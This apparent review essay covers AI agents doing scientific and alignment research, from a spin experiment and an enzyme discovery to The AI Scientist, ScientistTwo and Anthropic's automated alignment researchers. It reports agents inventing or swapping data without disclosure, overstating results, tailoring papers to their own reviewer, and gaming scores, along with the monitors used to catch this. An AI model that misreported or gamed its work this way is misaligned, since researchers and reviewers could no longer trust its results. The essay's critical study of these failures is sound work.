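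The principal investigator eventually chose a calibration question, which was how many sequences of microwave pulses a physicist has to measure to predict the average response to all the others. Each sequence has up to L pulses that differ only in phase, the point in the microwave's cycle at which a pulse starts. The principal investigator proved that the answer is exactly L² + 1.

The proof depends on the fact that a single spin's response to a new sequence is a weighted sum of its responses to the measured ones:

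p(new) = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + … + hₙpₙ

The weights h depend on the sequences but not on the spin, so the same sum holds for the average over all the spins, whatever their individual errors. With at most one pulse, the phase makes no difference, so two measurements are enough, one without a pulse and one with. With up to six pulses and five possible phases for each pulse after the first, there are 3,907 sequences, and 37 well-chosen ones predict the rest. The original proposal gave an upper bound of 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements for L pulses. For three pulses that is 91, but only 10 are needed.

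The theorem assumes that each spin's error stays the same throughout a sequence, which might be false in a real diamond. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the assumption held well enough to make useful predictions.

The principal investigator rejected the first experimental design because an ordinary interpolation method would have predicted the same results as the theorem. In the second design, the agents would measure ten sequences and predict four others. The theorem predicted a particular contrast among those four, while two interpolation methods predicted no contrast. Before the run, the principal investigator fixed ten accuracy criteria and a set of controls, and specified that the run would be inconclusive if any control failed.

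The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should not have changed the signal, but it did. The agent in charge of the instrument found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning. It had also jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when a member of the laboratory switched on the lights. The instrument had been alternating every ten minutes between two programs with different phases, so it had measured the drifting signal at different times for each program.

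The agents kept the criteria and changed the measurement. In a short trial, alternating every 30 seconds still failed the controls, but switching phases within a single program passed. The agents then reran the experiment for six hours with the sequences in a randomised order, and it passed every check. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4, against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3, in thousandths of the detector's unit.

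The inconclusive verdict required less judgement than it may seem, because the principal investigator was applying a rule it had already written. More impressively, when a seemingly successful run failed that rule, the agents looked for the cause instead of relaxing the rule. In the experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, older models seldom revised a belief when the evidence went against it. But one published study is not enough to tell how often the newer agents would behave this well. The accuracy criteria were also fairly generous, since the contrast only had to be within 20% of the prediction. In addition, the principal investigator saw reports from the instrument's agent rather than the raw data.

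People built the apparatus, described it to the agents and set limits on voltage and power. They also decided how to divide the roles and required the agents to fix criteria in advance, so the broad method was theirs. The agents wrote the specific criteria. The manager agent also introduced a rule because of past failures, a list of exclusions, but it governed only one search in one laboratory.

### Slow and noisy feedback

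The agents in Tokyo tested four predictions in two six-hour runs, plus trials. For the theoretical part of the same study, a supercomputer did calculations that a light switch could not disturb, producing 252,620 exact bounds on how far off the predictions could be if the spins' errors changed during a sequence.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same comparison between mathematics and biomedicine. In mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a solution at once and for almost nothing, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. A biomedical experiment is slow and expensive, and its result may only partly answer the question. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries with AI have been in areas where verification is relatively fast.

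Noise makes the problem worse because a system first has to decide whether a surprising result reflects the world or a fault in the instrument. The Tokyo agents could tell because they had included controls that didn't depend on their theory. Those controls took up instrument time that could have gone to testing more predictions, and a system rewarded only for confirmed predictions would have little reason to include them.

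### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, the company wrote that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

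One report described a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, made up of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a repeated stretch of DNA. An agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this was useful because conventional search software sorts sequences by features people have specified in advance, and so misses other oddities. Human experts can spot them but cannot read billions of sequences. If language models can reliably spot such oddities at that scale, they avoid a weakness of A-Lab, whose software compared each powder with structures it already had.

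Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory tests and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. So the repeats are active, and probably do something for the virus. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme works or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but it lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

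Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, one of them argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chair and chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a broader objection that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, while scientific knowledge normally comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools.

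The comparison with a microscope is not quite right, because the agents chose what to examine more closely. Anthropic can also point out that CRISPR began as an unexplained repeat, but biologists value CRISPR because later researchers worked out its function, and here that work has barely started. People chose the question, the agents found a promising lead and checked it against the literature, and people did the experiments.

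There is also a dispute over whether the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies it, and he has stopped using Claude.

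Even if Mestre is right about who found the pattern first, the agents could have found it independently, since a literature search would not turn up unpublished work. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show the agent recognising the repeats directly from the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of how the search went, but they cannot show what the model learned in training, so an outsider would also need to know what was in the training data to rule out Mestre's suspicion.

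## The AI Scientist and the checking of automated papers

The AI Scientist turns a topic in machine learning into a finished research paper without a person writing or editing any of it. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed it with researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. Its experiments are run entirely as computer programs, so it doesn't need the furnaces or detectors that complicated the work in Berkeley and Tokyo. Its papers are still hard to check because they leave out much of the work that led to their results.

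### From an idea to a finished paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four phases: ideas, experiments, writing and review. A language model first proposes ideas in a field the user has chosen, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The system then searches a database of scientific literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

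The experiments run in one of two modes. In the template mode, a person supplies a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments, changes the program for each one and runs the experiments in order. If the program crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries to fix the program, up to four times. The system records the results in notes written like a laboratory journal.

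In the open-ended mode, the system writes its own program and explores a tree of experiments. It extends several branches at once, repairing versions that failed and refining versions that worked. The search goes through four stages: a basic working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next.

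In one run, the system studied how to stop a neural network from relying on superficial clues. It began with images of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading shortcut to the answer. In later versions, it fixed a crash, evened out the mix of colours and digits, and added photographs of faces and birds.

The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and graphs, and searches the literature for work to cite. A program called the Automated Reviewer then writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision. In the open-ended mode, producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

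The AI Scientist automates the method that machine-learning researchers already use. They also search the literature, tune a first version, run ablations and write up the result in the same sections. In the template mode, the model is prompted to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student". The system chooses its own hypotheses, but people fixed the order of the stages, the rules for moving between them and the format of the paper.

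### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference, with the organisers' consent. One passed review with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand to do with any AI-generated paper.

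The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One success in three is below the workshop's rate, but three papers are too few to show that the system was worse than a typical author. If each paper had a 70% chance, at most one of the three would succeed about one time in five.

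People also helped select the papers by picking the most promising output at each stage and checking that an idea fit the workshop and that the code implemented it correctly. They didn't alter the papers. The workshop's theme was unexpected and negative results, which suited a system whose ideas often fail.

Peer review is a noisy test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. They add that a developer can submit many generated papers and report only the ones that were accepted. Lu and colleagues avoided this by reporting all three results and submitting to no other venue.

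The Automated Reviewer appears to do as well as people, but it makes different mistakes. Its balanced accuracy on papers from 2025 was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers at NeurIPS. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that conferences had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17% but were more likely to turn down a good paper. The comparison is approximate because the two groups judged papers from different conferences. Still, leniency is the worse fault in a reviewer that has to screen papers from a system that can produce them cheaply.

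### Four hidden failures

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether automated research contains mistakes that a reader of the resulting paper would miss. They studied Agent Laboratory and the open-ended version of The AI Scientist, both open-source systems.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could know it from training. The data were rows of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule set the correct label for each row, "accept" or "reject". For example, a row might have to contain exactly three triangles and have a red shape in fourth place to be accepted. Because they controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, they could look for one kind of failure at a time.

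Luo and colleagues first looked at the choice of benchmarks, the datasets researchers use to compare methods. An easy benchmark can make a weak method look good. They made 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each system to choose four, in 1,000 runs. Difficulty did not affect Agent Laboratory's choices. When it made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist preferred easy benchmarks, but only if the prompt listed the best existing score on each one. Easy benchmarks made up 47% of its choices with the scores and 18% without them. It chose before running any experiments, so it couldn't have based its choices on its own method's results.

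Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, so that a method scores well on examples it has in effect already seen. To detect it, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest leakage. They found no leakage in 20 runs of each system.

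They did, however, find that The AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up its own in four runs, scoring 100% in three and 97% in the fourth. It did not always disclose this in the paper. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes similar behavior in a test of seven language models. The data for a task were missing, and all seven models invented data instead of reporting that they could not do the task. With less pressure to finish, they hid the substitution less often but still made it.

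Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted some labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist consistently reported the more flattering measure, but their choices were arbitrary. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist replaced both measures with others in 16 of 40 runs.

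The clearest failure was post-hoc selection bias, which means trying many methods on the test data and reporting the one that did best. The best score is then partly due to luck. Suppose 20 methods are each right 70% of the time in the long run, and a researcher tries them all on 1,000 test examples. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score nearly 73% on average, although it is no better than the others. Researchers avoid this by using separate validation data to choose a method and using the test data only once, at the end.

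To see whether the systems also used test scores to choose experiments, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. The ranking was the same on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiments.

The AI Scientist originally chose the top experiment 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. After the reversal, it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. It chose the top experiment 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and the bottom one 10% of the time, up from 1%.

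Some of this shift may have been reasonable caution, since a method that does very well in validation and badly in the test looks suspect. But the part of the program that makes the choice should never have seen the test scores. People designed both systems to show it those scores, and could largely fix the problem by hiding them until the end.

### Auditing the paper or the whole process

Readers of a finished paper would have little chance of noticing these failures. Luo and colleagues measured this by asking a language model to audit 200 projects for each type of failure. Half of the projects contained the failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers had inserted some of the failures by hand. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the generated code and the logs of every step.

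| Failure | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the auditor did barely better than chance. The logs helped because they included experiments that the paper left out, and the code showed how the system had actually split the data. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for automated research.

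An audit this accurate would still be only a first filter. Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct, and someone would have to check them all. The auditor was a single model from 2025, so newer models or human experts may do better.

### ScientistTwo

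A Google system has since produced much stronger results. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it problems from 107 papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and it improved on the published human method in 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

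ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ways to fix them. It tests the most novel ideas on part of the benchmark, drops those that do poorly and tests the rest on all of it. It then uses the record of successes and failures to propose better ideas. Once it has chosen the best one, it runs ablations and drafts a paper. An AI reviewer criticises the draft, and other agents run new experiments to answer the criticism.

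Nam and colleagues also audited the papers and their code, using four checks from *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an earlier system. The checks test whether the code reproduces the reported scores, whether it follows the task's rules, whether the references exist and whether the paper describes the method the code uses. An early version of ScientistTwo reproduced all its scores but broke the rules in one of 50 projects and invented 19 of 1,840 references. In 11 of the 50 papers, the description of the method did not match the code. Nam and colleagues then added an agent to correct each kind of fault, and the 49 remaining papers passed every check.

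This is progress on the problems Luo and colleagues found, but it leaves out the most serious one. ScientistTwo chooses its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, and none of the four checks covers how many ideas it tried before choosing. If a good score was partly luck, rerunning the same code would reproduce the score.

The evidence about the quality of the papers is mixed. The AI reviewer that ScientistTwo uses to improve its drafts accepted 92% of the final papers, while a separate AI reviewer from Stanford accepted 72%. Nam and colleagues recorded the effect of each round of revision on 49 of the papers. The first round raised acceptance by both reviewers. The second raised acceptance by the internal reviewer from 80% to 94%, but acceptance by the Stanford reviewer fell from 73% to 69%. That is a drop of only two papers, but it suggests that the system had begun to tailor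 its papers to its own reviewer.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that an automated reviewer in that study, which saw only the manuscripts, rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission. Reviews that also considered the code and data showed that this rating was too generous.

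Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers and rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's experiments but slightly preferred the methods in the human papers. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not consistently match the papers that conferences select as highlights. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most of the evidence about the system comes from its developers, and reports finding no public release.

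### Tests with weaker results

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of a research paper that was finished but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. The paper's authors then graded what the agents wrote. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two such questions, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model for each, plus computing time for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The human authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

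The agents had started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was also small, with only two questions.

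In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

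Newer models do better, though not yet reliably. *Into the Unknown* (2026) graded nine agents on 15 open research problems, and none of the 135 submissions met every requirement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all the integrity checks on 11 problems, while six of the nine agents did not pass them all on even one problem. A single missed item failed a submission, but when the threshold was 90% of the items in each part, GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 15 problems.

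OpenAI has made a more favourable claim about its own work. In July 2026, as Kirgis and colleagues note, it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page technical documentation does not mention this contribution.

### Why the results differ

ScientistTwo's success and the rejections that Kirgis and colleagues report both involved agents that relied on Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model is not the main reason for the difference. The agents started from very different points. ScientistTwo received a method that human researchers had published, along with its code, its datasets and a score to beat. The agents in Epoch AI's test had to find the main idea themselves, and those in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

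The standard of success also differed. ScientistTwo could try many ideas and succeeded if one of them beat the published method, even by a few per cent. Epoch AI measured its agents against the full gain from one particularly good idea. Kirgis and colleagues relied on people who had spent months on the same question and would have noticed a weak experiment that a hurried reviewer might have missed.

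OpenAI's claim is about a different kind of work, in which a model helps researchers with their own project. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote that people in AI companies still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A model can therefore save researchers weeks of work without being able to choose the question or judge the result itself.

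Based on these results, agents seem good at improving something when a program can score each attempt, but much worse at deciding what to attempt and whether the result is worth reporting. They would need to make those decisions well to have a scientific method of their own. The gap may be closing, since the two studies with the worst results tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced by December 2026.

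### Observability, attribution and reproducibility

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Belinda Mo argues that agents undermine the way scientists check one another, however capable the agents become. Science relies partly on social pressure. Colleagues can ask a researcher why an experiment is missing from a paper, and a researcher who lies may lose their career. An agent faces no such risk, and its answer may not describe how it reached the result.

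Mo calls the three resulting problems observability, attribution and reproducibility. An agent may run for weeks and try thousands of configurations, which is more than a supervisor can follow, and it cannot take responsibility if the result is wrong. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a company can change a model without telling its users, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat even with the original instructions.

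This does not mean people have to understand the model's inner workings. Mo uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how a scientist arrives at an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene had come to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence. A neural network found patterns in the mathematics of knots that suggested new conjectures. Nobody could follow its reasoning, but mathematicians then proved the resulting theorems. Most sciences have no equivalent of proof, so Mo wants a detailed record of the work to take its place.

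Research software would create this record automatically as the agent works. The record would store the agent's prompts, outputs and decisions, along with the exact version of the model, its settings and the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). Like the record that Yin and colleagues propose for laboratories, it would link each conclusion to its evidence. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, the software would flag everything that depended on it.

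People could not read all of this, so Mo proposes several levels of checking. Programs would check every result for consistency, people would inspect a random sample and anything unusual, and experts would fully review the most important claims. An agent would have to stop for human approval at set points, for example before moving from exploration to a formal test. Each paper would name the person responsible for verifying each of the AI's contributions.

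Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and the same share reported any method of checking that their findings were new. The novelty figure is less certain because two people who independently classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released files.

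Luo and colleagues' experiments support the case for detailed records, since their auditor was much more accurate when it had the logs and code. Mo's estimate of how fast the problem is growing is less convincing. It starts from the finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Mo calculates that if people's capacity to check results stays the same, the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. But a task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as many claims to check. The calculation also leaves out checking by AI systems, which would presumably improve too.

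The proposal to name a responsible person would give readers someone to question, but that person may know little more than they do about thousands of decisions that an agent made overnight. Mo acknowledges other drawbacks, including storage needs, extra paperwork and the risk of exposing private data in the logs.

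## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic ran two experiments in which teams of Claude agents did research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. A program scored every attempt, and agents are best suited to work that can be scored this way. The agents also shared findings and code, and Anthropic tried several ways of organising them, so the experiments provide some evidence about which rules help a group of agents make progress and who came up with those rules.

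### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the first experiment, from April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, many of them wrongly, and the strong model learns the task from those labels. In the worst case, the strong model ends up no better than the weak one.

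The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (trained model − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A trained model that is right 75% of the time has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so it scores 0.5.

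Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. Each ran experiments in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and shared code through a common store. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes, so the agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. In five days, the agents reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores correspond to models that are right 67% and 89% of the time. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

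The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and saw the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test data into validation data, so the best score may be partly luck, as with ScientistTwo.

Results on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

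The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. It estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own leaning, trains on the result and repeats. Sonnet 4's leanings on the production data were too slight to correct the labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those leanings too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but according to the paper it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. Neither account reports a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

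People could understand the methods the agents found. One method, which scored 0.93, rewards the strong model for confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places, because a good judge prefers the same reply whichever comes first. This step needs no labels. Wen and colleagues call another method alien. It selects training examples partly by whether their labels agree with those of nearby examples in the strong model's internal representations. That is unusual, but a machine-learning researcher can understand it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them, although Anthropic warns that later agents could produce "alien science".

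### Different starting points

In the main run, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for interpreting a model's internals and that another change how much weight each training example received. A second team of nine agents started without suggestions. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human one.

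The agents without suggestions soon settled on the same few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy, which is higher when the agents are more spread out across the families. For nine agents, it would be about 3.2 bits if each worked on a different family and 0 if they all worked on the same one. The entropy fell quickly for the team without suggestions, while the other team stayed spread out.

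The agents had access to one another's findings, but this did not lead them to divide up the work. People fixed this problem, whereas in the Tokyo laboratory the manager agent's list of exclusions dealt with a similar one.

One team in each condition is weak evidence, and the results of the August experiment conflict with it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the August teams with a wider range of ideas did not score higher. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not help either. But the August agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, and the human ideas were specific rather than vague. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

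### The effect of a prescribed workflow

While developing the April experiment, the researchers also tried making the agents follow a fixed workflow, in which they had to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model in full and analyse the results. The agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow still rushed through planning and into full training. Agents without a workflow first tested the assumption in a small experiment and trained the model in full only if it held.

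Testing an idea's assumption before training a model can save a lot of time. Suppose full training takes two hours, a test takes ten minutes, and four in five assumptions are false. Training a model for each of ten ideas takes 20 hours. Testing the assumptions first takes 100 minutes, and training models for the two remaining ideas takes another four hours, so the total is less than six hours.

Anthropic says in its summary that too much structure badly hurt the agents' progress, but the evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. It comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues give no figures. They write that the pattern was consistent across many runs but that they had not validated it at full scale. A different fixed workflow that included the low-compute test might have done as well as no workflow.

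The finding suggests that agents can choose the order of their own steps and benefit from doing so, but it does not show that they invented a method. Wen and colleagues compare the agents' behaviour to that of expert researchers, who also test a doubtful assumption before an expensive experiment. A language model could have learned this habit from what people have written. Wen and colleagues also do not report that any agent compared two ways of working and persuaded the others to adopt the better one. The agents shared what they had learned about training models, but they did not change the rules people had set for the experiment.

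People chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score, set up the forum and proposed research directions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) understated their part by describing proposing directions as their only meaningful role. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become designing evaluations that agents can work towards without overfitting.

### Plans fixed before results

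In the August 2026 experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

The agents had much more structure this time. Before they started, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote an entry on each relevant method, including instructions for reproducing it. Each research agent began every attempt in a fresh session, so it kept a memory file of what it had tried and how each attempt had scored. It read the survey and a leaderboard of all the agents' methods, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and chose one.

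Before training the model, the agent wrote a "mini-paper" that explained the idea behind its method, cited at least five earlier works and specified the training data, objective and settings. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result and later posted it with the score.

Fixing the plan in advance stops researchers from adjusting their explanation to fit the outcome. Suppose an agent adds examples of polite disagreement to make a model less sycophantic, and the score rises only because the model now gives shorter answers. Without a fixed plan, the agent could write that it had been aiming for short answers all along, and readers would mistake an accident for a successful idea. Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister studies for the same reason, recording their plan before they collect data.

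The mini-papers specified less than the Tokyo agents' plan, which included criteria for success. A mini-paper had to describe the method and the reasons for trying it, but it did not have to include a prediction. Freezing the text also doesn't reduce the role of luck in picking the best of many attempts. The leaderboard helps a little, because it shows how many other methods the agents tried.

Automatic monitors read the code before training could begin. One rejected any method that broke the rules, for example by using test data or imitating a stronger model. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. An agent that edited its code afterwards needed new approval. The comparison between code and paper came before the experiment, whereas ScientistTwo's developers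 compared finished papers with their code. The monitor enforcing the rules ran on the same model as the research agents, so it could miss the same problems they did.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem and the score | People | People |
| Who chose the starting direction | People suggested a vague one to each agent | Agents, after reading the survey |
| Who set the order of the steps | Agents | People |
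| How agents described their methods | Forum posts and shared code | Mini-papers frozen before training, with the code |

The August experiment used a prescribed workflow, although the April one had suggested that workflows do harm. Chen and colleagues did not test agents free to order their own steps, so it is unclear whether the structure held the agents back. Some of the structure was necessary for checking, because if an agent may train the model first and write the paper later, nobody can tell whether the plan came before the result.

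Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared memory, using sycophancy as the example. When they removed the forum where agents could read one another's results, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so these results are only suggestive. The form of the memory also seemed to matter while the April experiment was being developed. Agents did best with a full copy of the findings in their own sandbox, where they could come across useful results by browsing, whereas a keyword search returned only what they already knew to look for.

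### Results on ten failures

The August score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40% overall (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2), while the ordinary average would be 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent cannot succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

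Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up on models up to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave. Some agents in both experiments tried to game the score, and the main results exclude the attempts the researchers caught.

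Anthropic also says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the tests cannot establish this. A method failed the capability check only if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on a test of general ability. The appendix to the full study shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that the models' abilities were unchanged.

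In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is more encouraging than the April result on a production model, but Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on the same kind of audit used to measure the 65%, so some of the improvement may be specific to that audit.

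### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and for each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

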